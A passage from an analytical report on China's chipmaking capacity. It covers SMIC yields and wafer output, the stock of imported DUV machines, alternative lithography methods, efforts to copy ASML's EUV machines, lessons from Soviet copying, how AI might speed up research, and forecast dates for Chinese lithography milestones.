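Published figures for SMIC's yield are mostly hearsay. In 2023 some commentators put the yield of N+2 at 10 percent. Patel, Ahmad and Xie thought this was nonsense. Their sources in China reported about 0.14 defects per square centimetre, roughly twice TSMC's level, and they added that the circuits in teardown photographs looked clean and that phones with the chip performed alike. Two years later SemiAnalysis was less positive, and *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called the yields of SMIC's 7 nm processes poor. For 5 nm, a press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki gave an expected yield of around 30 percent and expected prices 50 percent above TSMC's. AI Futures Project writes that SMIC has apparently not reached a viable yield at that node.

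These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because yield depends on the size of the chip. In the simplest model, a chip of area A on a process with D defects per unit area works with probability e^(−A × D). The table applies the 2023 rumour, and half that level for TSMC, to chips of different sizes:

| Piece of silicon | Area | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
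| Kirin 9030 phone processor | 140 mm² | 82% | 91% |
| Ascend 950 AI chip, one of two dies | 400 mm² | 57% | 76% |
| Ascend 910C AI chip, one of two dies | 665 mm² | 39% | 63% |

So a process can be good for phone chips but poor for large AI chips. The model's yield estimates can be too high because it doesn't account for chips that work but run too slowly or too hot, and too low because it omits the spare circuits that designers include to get around defects.

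The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI processor in 2025, had two large pieces of silicon (dies). TSMC made many of these dies. For the Ascend 950 in 2026, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei shrank each die by 40 percent. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, thinks Huawei did this to improve yield.

### Wafers and AI chips

SMIC's advanced capacity is also uncertain. Patel, Ahmad and Xie estimated it in 2023 from the number of lithography machines in SMIC's first 7 nm fab. They had heard that the fab would have 15, and assumed that each could expose 165 wafers an hour and that each wafer needed 60 passes. Running day and night, 15 machines would make about 1.8 million passes a month, enough for 30,000 wafers. By 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated SMIC's total capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month, growing to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this conservative.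 These figures leave out the fabs that Huawei is building.

For AI chips, the estimates for 2025 nearly agree. SemiAnalysis counted 805,000 Ascends and Epoch AI 800,000. Much of that output was not really Chinese, since Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. The estimates for 2026 are much further apart:

- In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected no more than 300,000 Ascend 910Cs if Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and over 5 million if memory were no obstacle.
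- RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* passed on a report of up to 1.6 million dies. Many Ascends contain two dies, so this could mean as few as 800,000 finished chips.
- Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million chips. It added up what each source of memory could support, including stockpiled and smuggled HBM, and the total agrees with a figure in the *Wall Street Journal*.

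Epoch AI's estimate is the most recent and best documented. It is higher than the 300,000 mainly because half of the 1.5 million chips use a slower kind of memory that SemiAnalysis had dismissed as unsuitable for leading models.

Huawei's output is still small when measured in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s, and that Nvidia's 2026 production of about 5.9 million chips is equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei therefore produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or at most 6 percent within the estimate's range of uncertainty. Its Ascend 950 performs 2 quadrillion operations a second in a low-precision format (FP4), compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300. At a slightly higher precision, the 950 is about half as fast as the H100 from 2022. Somala and Bye (2026) conclude in *How far behind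 Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei is about four years behind and will probably remain so until 2030.

The lack of EUV hurts Huawei in two ways. TSMC makes Nvidia's newest chips, the Rubin generation, on a process with about twice the density of N+3. Nvidia's B300 uses an older process but contains about twice as much silicon as Huawei's 950, because Nvidia can use dies of nearly the maximum size, around 850 mm², while Huawei has to keep its dies small to get an acceptable yield.

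It is less clear whether SMIC's capacity limits Huawei today. A wafer holds about 140 dies the size of the 950's. At a 57 percent yield, that is enough for 40 chips. The roughly 1.1 million Ascend 950s that Epoch AI estimates would therefore need only about 2,200 wafers a month, under 4 percent of the 60,000 that SemiAnalysis attributes to SMIC. This supports the view that memory is the tighter limit, but there are also signs that SMIC is short of capacity. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, call SMIC's limited 7 nm capacity a more immediate constraint on China's effort to replace Nvidia than the ability to design chips. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reports that SMIC was using 93.7 percent of its capacity across all its processes and raising prices. In September 2026 Huawei admitted that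 supply could not keep up, according to Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

A shortage at SMIC is hard to explain when Huawei needs so few wafers. Phone chips take up a good part of SMIC's advanced lines, and Huawei may get its wafers ahead of smaller customers. If that doesn't account for the shortage, SMIC's real capacity or yield must be well below SemiAnalysis's estimates.

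### The imported machines as a ceiling

China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024, by AI Futures Project's count. Some may be older models without immersion, and the count leaves out machines that arrived before or since. If each machine exposes 165 wafers an hour and each wafer needs 60 passes, 180 machines could process about 356,000 wafers a month at 7 nm, as a rough upper limit. SMIC's estimated 60,000 wafers a month would need only about 30 of them.

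China won't get near that limit. Machines stop for maintenance, and most of them make memory or ordinary chips for cars and appliances, which China also needs. More advanced processes also need more passes per wafer. At 90 passes, the same 180 machines could process only 238,000 wafers. But in an emergency China could move machines from ordinary chips to AI chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2023 that SMIC alone had more than a hundred DUV machines and could use them to make over 100,000 wafers a month at 7 nm. A ban on new machines would therefore take years to stop the growth of China's AI chip output, and might not reduce it.

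China's stock of DUV machines limits its chip output because it has few ways to add to that stock. Chinese toolmakers are aiming for about five DUV machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. Dutch controls still allow Chinese fabs to import one capable model, ASML's NXT:1980Di, but the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would end this.

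Restricting servicing could lower the ceiling much faster. The machines need regular replacement parts from ASML, Nikon and Canon. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024) argued in *Fab Whack-A-Mole* that the United States could require a licence to sell or service any equipment with American content, and that this would leave China's existing advanced fabs crippled, if not inoperable, within six months. Nobody has tested this. Chinese engineers could keep some machines running with parts from others, which would make the decline gradual. If the stock shrank by a tenth each year, a rate invented for illustration, half of it would be left after about six and a half years. Even a gradual decline matters for controls meant to last decades, because machines bought in the early 2020s will not run that long without a source of parts.

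Diversion between fabs helps China get around American rules, which restrict some fabs but let others import equipment for less advanced chips. SMIC has a restricted fab and an unrestricted one joined by a bridge, and an automated track can carry wafers between them. A company linked to Huawei built an unrestricted fab across the street from a restricted one. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, and concluded that governments should treat all fabs in China as interchangeable. If they are right, what matters is the total number of machines in the country, which rules about individual fabs do little to reduce.

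Know-how is also spreading between fabs. According to STEEL Team and colleagues, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 manufacturing processes to a competitor, Hua Hong. More companies will then be able to use their DUV machines to make advanced chips.

Most of these figures come from SemiAnalysis, which sells its research to the industry and has campaigned for stricter controls. It declared in 2023 that the controls had failed, but wrote in 2025 that they had effectively constrained Chinese production.

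### Other ways to print fine patterns

A different patterning method could make EUV machines and the stock of DUV machines less important. Several are in development, but they have advanced further in the laboratory than in any fab.

Some Chinese teams produce EUV light from a tin plasma, as ASML does, but heat the tin differently. According to Asia Times, a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology combines a laser with an electrical discharge and gets about 100 watts of EUV light. ASML's source delivers close to 600. With a sixth of the light, a machine would expose roughly a sixth as many wafers, and some analysts doubt that this kind of source can become much stronger. Another group, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, uses a solid-state laser, which Chinese industry already makes in large numbers. The group converted 3.42 percent of the laser's energy into EUV light, but commercial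 use needs about 5.5 percent.

Particle accelerators could produce far more light. In steady-state microbunching, the method Tsinghua University is pursuing, electrons circulate in a ring and a laser gathers them into bunches shorter than the wavelength of the light they will emit. The light waves from the electrons then add up instead of partly cancelling out, so the power grows with the square of the number of electrons in a bunch. Tsinghua researchers and German colleagues demonstrated the bunching at a ring in Berlin in 2021, but with infrared light and for a single turn. They have yet to show a continuous, powerful beam at 13.5 nm. Tsinghua has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, near Beijing.

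The American company xLight also uses an accelerator to drive a free-electron laser, in which magnets make electrons wiggle and emit light. It plans to feed the light into ASML's machines, which would strengthen ASML's position more than threaten it. Even a perfect light source from Tsinghua's project would leave China without the mirrors, stages and photoresist. AI Futures Project calls for heavy scepticism about all such projects, though it doesn't rule them out.

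Substrate, another American start-up, wants to replace EUV machines with ones that use X-rays, which have a shorter wavelength than EUV light. In 2025 it published images of patterns with features of about 12 nm. It has not shown a working chip with dozens of aligned layers, or a machine that prints wafers at a commercial speed. An earlier X-ray method, which IBM pursued in the 1980s and 1990s, had problems partly because of its masks. Ordinary lithography prints the mask's pattern at a quarter of its size, but X-rays are so hard to focus that the old method could not shrink the pattern, and its masks needed features as small as those on the chip.

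Nanoimprint lithography has got closer to the market. The machine presses a patterned stamp into a liquid coating, hardens the coating with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp off. The light's wavelength doesn't limit how fine the pattern can be, and Canon, which sells the machines, gives a minimum line width of 14 nm. Canon delivered one to a research consortium in Texas in 2024, and the Japanese memory maker Kioxia has worked with the technique for years. But because the stamp touches every chip it prints, it wears out, and any dirt or damage on it repeats from chip to chip. Aligning stamps from layer to layer is also difficult. No chipmaker is known to use nanoimprint for advanced processors in volume. Memory is the likelier first use because its repetitive patterns and spare cells make it more tolerant of defects. Canon would also need the Japanese government's approval to export the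 machines to China.

Electron beams can already draw finer lines than a chip needs, which is why mask makers use them, but they are slow because they draw the pattern spot by spot. A 300 mm wafer has room for about 700 trillion spots 10 nm across. A beam that exposed a billion spots per second would take eight days to finish one layer, compared with 16 seconds for ASML's latest standard EUV machine. Using thousands of beams at once helps, but the Dutch company Mapper, which tried to build such a machine for chip production, went bankrupt in 2018, and ASML bought its patents. The slowness might not matter for a few hundred specialised chips a year, but a large AI cluster needs tens of thousands of processors, each with dozens of layers.

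## Reverse engineering, hired engineers and AI-assisted research

China's most direct route to an EUV machine is to copy ASML's. A working design exists, ASML has shipped hundreds of machines, and some of the people who developed them now work in China. Copying also lets Chinese teams skip approaches that ASML abandoned, such as using xenon instead of tin in the light source. How much time this saves depends on how much they can learn from ASML's machines, documents and former employees.

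### What engineers learn by taking a machine apart

The laboratories that cut open Huawei's Kirin 9030 could measure its wires and infer how SMIC had patterned them. They couldn't tell how many of the chips on each wafer had failed, because they had only working chips. Reverse engineering generally has this problem, since a finished product contains little information about the failed attempts.

Taking chips apart is an established business. Engineers can list a product's components, watch its signals while it runs, cut through it to see what it is made of, or strip a chip layer by layer and reconstruct the circuit from photographs. Patent lawyers and competitors pay for this work, and security researchers use it to look for flaws. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) surveyed two decades of academic research on it and found that the field is growing and that its knowledge is scattered among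 separate communities.

The same methods partly work on a lithography machine. Engineers can draw its layout, identify parts that ASML bought from other companies, measure dimensions and analyse alloys. If they slice through an EUV mirror, they can count the layers of molybdenum and silicon and measure each one. But they can't learn how Zeiss polished the surface underneath, because the finished mirror retains no record of the long sequence of polishing, measuring and correcting.

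A copier also can't learn a part's tolerances from a single sample. If a bracket measures 10.003 mm, the designer may have wanted 10 mm and accepted an error of a hundredth of a millimetre, or may have needed exactly 10.003 mm. The copier has to make every dimension as precise as possible, which is expensive, or find out by trial which ones matter. Calibration causes a similar problem, because technicians measure the small errors in each machine's mirrors and stages and store corrections for them. A salvaged mirror therefore needs new corrections in its next machine.

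Fault diagnosis may be the hardest skill to copy. If a wafer comes out with blurred lines, the cause could be a vibration, a warm mirror, a bad batch of photoresist or an etching tool later in the process. Someone who has seen the fault before can recognise it quickly, but a newcomer may have to test every possibility. An analysis in War on the Rocks concludes that access to an EUV machine could speed up learning about its components and reveal some design choices, but would not provide experience in integrating the parts, relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain the machine.

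### How much tacit knowledge slows a copier

Much of the thinking about this comes from the history of nuclear weapons. *Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, explains that the sociologists of science Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi contrasted tacit knowledge with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and pass on in documents. Their 1995 paper, *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that bomb design depends so heavily on tacit knowledge that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if the designers died without successors.

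The newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* uses the Soviet bomb as an example of how missing know-how can slow copying. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. The Soviet designers who set out to copy it had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, but they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the American bomb. But the Soviet delay is not a clean measure of missing know-how, because much of the effort went into producing plutonium in a country that the war had devastated.

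Copying also saved little time in other cases. The United States opened a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of the first laboratory, Los Alamos, but their first two tests failed. One explosion didn't knock down the tower that held the device. The designers were trying new designs and materials, which also made failure more likely. Pakistan reportedly received bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two weapons from China in 1982, but this seems to have done little to speed up its programme.

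These two cases come from Dennis's article in the CIA's journal, *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*. Dennis draws a more modest conclusion than MacKenzie and Spinardi. A programme without tacit knowledge fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer, but the lack of it is unlikely to stop the programme altogether. Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment over time. Laboratories that wanted to copy DNA with the polymerase chain reaction once needed a technician with "golden hands", and now they buy a machine. Similarly, SMIC never had to learn how to polish a lens because its imported lithography machines came with polished lenses, but export controls make China acquire that skill itself.

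Economists and political scientists usually expect latecomers to have an advantage, since they can copy the leaders without paying for the research. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, who study military technology, argued against this in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018). They compared Germany's naval race against Britain before the First World War with China's attempts to imitate American stealth fighters, and concluded that the growing complexity of weapons has made them far harder to copy. In an interview, *Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), they explained why stolen designs don't solve the problem. The designs may be out of date, leave out details or contain instructions that make no sense to an outsider. Tiny errors, such as an impurity in a turbine blade, can destroy an engine, and a perfect component can corrode because of the metal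 next to it.

Even rare flaws add up across the 100,000 or so parts in a copied EUV machine. If each part independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a serious flaw, the machine would have a 37 percent chance of containing none. At 1 in 10,000, the chance would be about 0.005 percent. Engineers can replace a bad part once they find it, but finding it takes diagnostic experience that a copier lacks.

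Mauro Gilli used the example of jet engines to answer the most common objection to the Gillis' argument, that a state with enough political will can succeed. China had worked on jet engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before 2019, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests and its engineers didn't know why. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) added that even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

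China has made progress since then. Army Recognition's *China's J-20A stealth fighter finally flies with WS-15 engines* (2026) describes pictures from January 2026 of a J-20A that appears to have the new Chinese engine and is painted in the primer typical of production aircraft. The pictures can't show how long the engine lasts. If it is reliable, China succeeded by persisting for about four decades. The Gillis said that imitation had become harder, not impossible, so the engine doesn't refute them, but it does make their argument a poor reason to expect permanent control.

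In the 1960s, however, the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked three young physicists who knew nothing about weapons to design an atomic bomb from unclassified information, and they succeeded, according to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. They never had to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accepted that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude bomb fairly quickly. Much of this may not apply to lithography, because a bomb only has to work once, while an EUV machine has to place patterns to within about a nanometre on thousands of wafers a day.

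### The Shenzhen prototype

Almost everything public about China's attempt to copy ASML's EUV machines comes from a Reuters investigation of December 2025, republished as Daily Sabah's *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). According to two people with knowledge of the project, a team of former ASML engineers completed a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. The prototype produces EUV light but had not made a working chip at the time of the report.

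The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the participating companies and state institutes, which together employ thousands of engineers. The project is part of a semiconductor programme under Ding Xuexiang, a close associate of President Xi Jinping, and is kept extremely secret. One veteran ASML engineer received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues inside who were also using aliases. Huawei staff on semiconductor teams often sleep at work and may not go home during the week.

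The recruits included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers and scientists, who still knew a great deal but faced fewer professional constraints. Reuters's sources said that without them, reverse engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible.

The team salvages parts from older ASML machines and buys others from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of companies that hide the final buyer. It also uses export-restricted parts from Nikon and Canon. Banks regularly auction old chipmaking equipment, and sellers were still offering older ASML lithography machines on a Chinese auction site in October 2025.

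About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and put them back together. A camera over each desk films the work, and anyone who reassembles a component successfully gets a bonus. Handling the parts is a sensible way to build tacit knowledge, and the film preserves some of what the graduates did, but neither can teach them how the suppliers made the parts.

ASML's most advanced machines are about the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons. The Chinese team failed to match that size and made its prototype many times larger to get more power. The prototype fills most of a factory floor, which is acceptable for tests. The optics are a more serious weakness, because the researchers have struggled to get mirrors comparable to Zeiss's. An institute in Changchun got the machine running by finding a way to feed the EUV light into its optical system, but the optics still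 need a lot of work.

The government wants the prototype to produce its first working chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. ASML took eleven years to get from its first working chips to chips that its customers could sell, so even success in 2028 could leave many years of work. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters that the next signs of real progress would be a powerful, reliable light source that doesn't contaminate the machine too much. Koch had no doubt that China could do it eventually.

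The evidence for the prototype is good but thin, as it rests mainly on anonymous sources. Nobody announced the Shenzhen machine, and the people who built it worked under false names, which suggests they were not seeking publicity. There is more reason to distrust Chinese announcements in this field. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress to win recognition and money from Beijing, and that claims of a Chinese 5 nm capability circulated for years and proved false.

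Public demonstrations have continued, but they deserve more suspicion. In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and said that 90 percent of its components were Chinese. According to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), the prototype delivers 15 watts, about a fortieth of the power of ASML's source. Langdao promises a commercial version in three to five years. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, said that announcements like this may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Ahn added that a South Korean company, Esol, could truthfully claim to have printed a pattern with its own EUV source, but that this would mean little for commercial production.

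The older DUV technology seems to be moving faster. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported in July that a Shanghai company had begun mass production of immersion machines and planned to deliver them to major Chinese chipmakers that year. Ahn remembers an earlier Chinese DUV machine that attracted attention a few years ago, but as far as Ahn knows, no fab has used it for mass production. Deliveries alone won't show that the new machines are competitive. Chipmakers would also have to run large numbers of wafers through them when they could use ASML's.

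### Espionage and hired engineers

Hackers from China have broken into ASML and related institutions several times, according to AI Futures Project, and ASML wrote in its 2023 annual report that attacks were becoming more frequent. ASML limits who can see EUV information, even among its own staff, but AI Futures Project expects that a determined effort by the Chinese state would overwhelm the company's defences. Hackers could steal drawings, source code and test results, but these would mainly help people who already know how to use them.

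The courts have done little to deter theft of trade secrets. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer accused of stealing them. The defendant filed for bankruptcy and, according to court documents, continued to work in Beijing with government support. The case concerned software for computational lithography, the calculations that adjust a mask's pattern so it prints correctly. Software is probably the easiest part of lithography to steal, because most of what makes it work is in the code.

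China hires chip experts from abroad to get knowledge that nobody has written down. A recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered them help with buying a home and signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). The recruits included Lin Nan, who had led ASML's work on light source technology. Huawei's recruiters have approached ASML's Chinese employees in the Netherlands since at least 2020. European privacy law makes it hard for ASML to track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. After the Reuters report, Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) quoted a prominent China watcher who called the affair a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

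Experts have long thought that people matter more than documents in building chipmaking equipment. AI Futures Project cites a 2021 survey in which seven specialists rated skilled people about as important to China's ability to build this equipment as investment, access to blueprints and access to machines to inspect combined. The sample is small, but SMIC's history supports their view.

SMIC hired heavily from TSMC in its early years, and TSMC accused it of stealing trade secrets. SMIC paid $175 million to settle the dispute in 2005, and in 2009 it agreed to pay another $200 million and give TSMC some of its shares. SMIC's most important hire, Liang Mong Song, had been a senior researcher at TSMC and then helped Samsung catch up with it. Liang joined SMIC as co-chief executive in 2017, when the company was still struggling with 28 nm chips, and brought other engineers along. SMIC was producing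 14 nm chips in 2019 and 7 nm chips by about 2022. TSMC had needed about seven years to get from 28 nm to 7 nm.

Liang's success is a poor guide to how fast hired engineers could produce a Chinese EUV machine. His team had to supply only the know-how for using DUV machines, because SMIC could buy the same ones that TSMC used and ASML's staff helped keep them running. The engineers in Shenzhen also have to build the machine itself. Former ASML staff can explain the light source and how the parts fit together, but the people who know how to polish the mirrors work for Zeiss. This fits the state of the prototype, which produces light but has poor optics.

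Secrecy also makes hired experts less useful. Huawei isolates its teams so that none knows what the others are working on. People who use false names and can't discuss their work with other teams will find it hard to cooperate as closely as ASML's and TSMC's engineers did.

### The Soviet policy of copying

The Soviet Union made copying chips and computers a national policy. It started with simple American chips in the 1960s. At the end of that decade, its leaders decided to base their main line of computers on IBM's System/360 and gave up most of their own designs. Soviet engineers later copied Intel's processors, sometimes by photographing the circuits layer by layer. Engineers at the American company DEC expected such copying, and in the 1980s they put a taunt in Russian on one of their chips for whoever copied it.

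Copying worked in the sense that the Soviet Union got usable products, but the lag did not shrink:

| American product | Introduced | Soviet copy |
|---|---|---|
| IBM System/360 | 1964 | early 1970s |
| Intel 8080 | 1974 | late 1970s |
| Intel 8086 | 1978 | mid-1980s |

The Intel 8080 was a fairly simple chip, and the copy came about four or five years later. The copy of the more complex 8086 came around seven years later. If the number of transistors on the best chips doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of nearly 6 in five years and 11 in seven.

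Anyone copying a product can't start until the original is on sale, and by the time the copy is in production the leader has moved on. IBM replaced the System/360 in 1970, before the first Soviet versions of it were ready. A chip's circuits were also much easier to copy than the process for making it. Soviet fabs had dirtier rooms, less pure materials and lower yields, and a Western embargo made the best equipment hard to get. Soviet factories sold few chips to ordinary consumers, so they got less practice than American and Japanese factories. Copying also took up the careers of engineers who might have designed new computers.

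Small departures from the original caused trouble too. The Soviet Union used metric units and spaced the pins of its chips 2.5 mm apart, while American pins were a tenth of an inch, or 2.54 mm, apart. On a chip with 20 pins along each side, the difference adds up to about three quarters of a millimetre, enough to keep the chip from fitting properly into a Western socket.

China is in a better position than the Soviet Union was. It has a huge commercial electronics industry, many engineers who trained abroad and a large stock of imported machines. Its official strategy also goes beyond copying and has long called for absorbing foreign technology and then improving on it. But China faces the same timing problem. heise online expects high-NA machines to be established elsewhere by the time a Chinese version of today's standard EUV machine is in mass production.

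Because the Soviet Union lagged in chipmaking, the United States kept its lead in computing for decades. The Soviet Union still built thousands of nuclear missiles, because the missiles didn't need the best chips.

### What advanced AI could speed up

Soviet engineers had to work out American designs by hand, while Chinese engineers and ASML's now have AI systems to help them. AI Futures Project calls the effect of AI on China's progress a large source of uncertainty, and nobody has measured it well. What follows is partly speculation, especially about robots and automated research.

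AI can already help with software. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and AI Futures Project thinks that coding agents available in 2026 could make a meaningful difference to it. Computational lithography is another good candidate, because one program can propose a mask pattern and another can simulate how it would print. AI can also help engineers simulate heat, vibration and the behaviour of the tin plasma before they build anything. It can help with chip design too, but better designs would get more out of SMIC's existing processes without bringing an EUV machine closer. All this work happens on computers, so an AI system can try thousands of variants and quickly get a result for each.

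Physical trials are much slower. Zeiss' mirrors take months to make, and a test wafer can spend months in a fab. Engineers must run a part for more than a year to confirm that it lasts 10,000 hours, unless they find a reliable way to age it faster. Better reasoning might reduce the number of trials they need, but it doesn't shorten each one.

A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose a share d of a programme's time goes to desk work and the rest to physical trials. If AI makes the desk work a times faster and the trials b times faster, then

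new length = old length × (d/a + (1 − d)/b)

The table applies this to an imaginary 15-year programme with 30 percent desk work. All the inputs are invented.

| Desk work | Physical trials | Length of programme |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times faster | no faster | 11 years |
| 100 times faster | no faster | 10.5 years |
| 10 times faster | 2 times faster | 5.7 years |
| 10 times faster | 4 times faster | 3.1 years |

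Making the desk work another ten times faster saves only half a year, while doubling the speed of the trials saves more than five years. AI's effect on how long the chokepoint lasts therefore depends mostly on how much it speeds up the trials, and there is much less evidence about that than about desk work.

AI could speed up the trials. Better simulations would let engineers skip some experiments, automated laboratories could run more of them at once, and AI systems might learn more from each result. This seems most promising for photoresist, where a robot could in principle mix, coat and test many recipes a day. It would help less with mirrors, because a factory that polished twenty in parallel would still have to wait for the results before it knew what to correct in the next batch. Engineers would also have to buy or build the robots and the precise measuring instruments that an automated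 laboratory needs, and some of those instruments are under export controls too.

AI might also reduce the value of tacit knowledge. Films of a hundred graduates reassembling components, together with sensor readings from the prototype, could help train a system to guide assembly or recognise faults. No public evidence shows that the Shenzhen team is doing this. If it worked, lithography would rely less on tacit knowledge, as happened with copying DNA after the machine was introduced, and the change would take much less time.

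ASML can use the same AI tools as a Chinese team, and it has better data. Hundreds of its EUV machines expose wafers in fabs every day, while China has a prototype that had not made a chip by late 2025. An AI system that diagnoses faults will probably learn more from ASML's records than from anything a Chinese team can collect. But a team copying the machines may gain more than ASML from AI that reads and combines decades of published papers and patents, since ASML already knows most of what is in them. It is unclear which effect is larger.

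Even if AI helps both sides equally, it shortens the delay that controls can impose. Suppose China is ten years behind ASML and AI doubles the pace of both. China is then still the same number of machine generations behind, but it needs only five years to reach ASML's current level. Controls would still preserve a lead in technology, but they would be much less useful for denying China a dangerous capability, because the hardware needed for that capability doesn't get more advanced when ASML improves its machines.

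## How long China and other latecomers need to build their own industry

A lithography machine goes through three stages before it adds much to a country's chip supply. A prototype shows that the design can make light or print a pattern under controlled conditions. During fab validation, a chipmaker runs wafers through the machine and measures how fast it works, how well it aligns one layer with the next, how many defects it causes and how often it breaks down. In volume production, the chipmaker relies on many such machines to make the chips it sells. In late 2026, China's newest immersion DUV machines were in fab validation, and its EUV work was still at the prototype stage.

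### Where China's machines stood in late 2026

The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* first reported on the DUV machines in July 2026. "Mass production" here means that a company has started building the machines in series, not that anyone is using them to make chips in volume. Only about five machines are planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. Potkin (2026), reporting for Reuters a day later, named the manufacturer as Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company founded in 2023 with 7 billion yuan ($1 billion) of registered capital. It has absorbed engineers from Yuliangsheng, a start-up with links to Huawei, and from SMEE, China's main lithography company for two decades.

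Accounts differ on whether the machines had left the factory by then. Potkin wrote on 28 July that SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT would probably receive them later in the year. DIGITIMES reported two days later that Aishengna had already delivered the first five (*China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation*, 2026). Li described the programme as moving towards limited commercial deployment (*China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*, 2026), which seems about right whichever account is correct.

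The machine reportedly makes chips at the 28 nm node with single exposures and could reach 7 nm with multipatterning. James notes that nobody has published its speed or its overlay, the error in aligning one layer with another. ASML's best immersion machines expose 330 wafers an hour with an overlay of 2.5 nm. Many critical parts of the Chinese machine still come from Japan, and late deliveries by suppliers caused the low output in 2026. The plan for 20 machines in 2027 therefore depends partly on Japan, which could restrict the parts.

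Five machines are less than 4 percent of what ASML ships in a year, but even small numbers could help China replace imported machines it can no longer keep running. If a ban on servicing disabled a tenth of China's roughly 180 recently imported DUV machines each year, it would lose 18 in the first year. Twenty domestic machines could replace them if they worked equally well. They probably won't at first, but even an advanced chip has many layers with fairly coarse patterns, and using weaker machines for those layers would free better ones for the fine layers.

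Many Chinese machines have never passed validation. SMEE completed a prototype for the 90 nm node in 2011, but its sales since have been negligible, according to AI Futures Project. An earlier type brought in about $50 million before SMEE dropped it for lack of interest. A Chinese semiconductor executive told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine in their fabs". But SMIC started testing one in 2025.

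China is much further behind in EUV. Langdao Silex's light source delivers 15 watts, about a fortieth of what ASML's does. If light were the only limit, an ASML machine that exposes 220 wafers an hour would expose only five or six with Langdao's source. ASML's pre-production machines ran at roughly 10 watts in 2012, and the company didn't reach the 250 watts required for volume production until 2017. Langdao also has only a light source, and the only publicly known complete Chinese EUV machine is the prototype in Shenzhen.

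### Dating China's machines by ASML's history

Low, Turner and Dean published the most detailed public forecast with AI Futures Project in June 2026, a month before the news about Aishengna. They estimated when Chinese immersion DUV machines capable of 7 nm production and Chinese EUV machines capable of 5 nm production or better would enter large-scale commercial use. They did not count prototypes.

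They used two methods, and both come down to simple addition. The industry method takes the time that the world's chip industry needed to get from the start of a technology to commercial success, and adds it to the year when China started. The product method looks for the old ASML machine that most resembles China's current one, and adds the time ASML took to get from there to the milestone. Each method gives an early and a late date:

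| Milestone and method | Chinese starting point | Time it took elsewhere | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUV, industry, early | 2002, founding of SMEE | 30 years, from the first DUV research machine (1988) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2032 |
| DUV, industry, late | 2011, SMEE's first DUV machine | 27 years, from ASML's first DUV machine (1991) to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2038 |
| DUV, product, early | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 8 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to its first 7 nm-capable one (2015) | 2033 |
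| DUV, product, late | 2025, Yuliangsheng's prototype | 11 years, from ASML's machines of 2007 to TSMC's 7 nm chips (2018) | 2036 |
| EUV, industry, early | 2015, "Made in China 2025" plan | 23 years, from the EUV LLC consortium (1997) to TSMC's 5 nm chips (2020) | 2038 |
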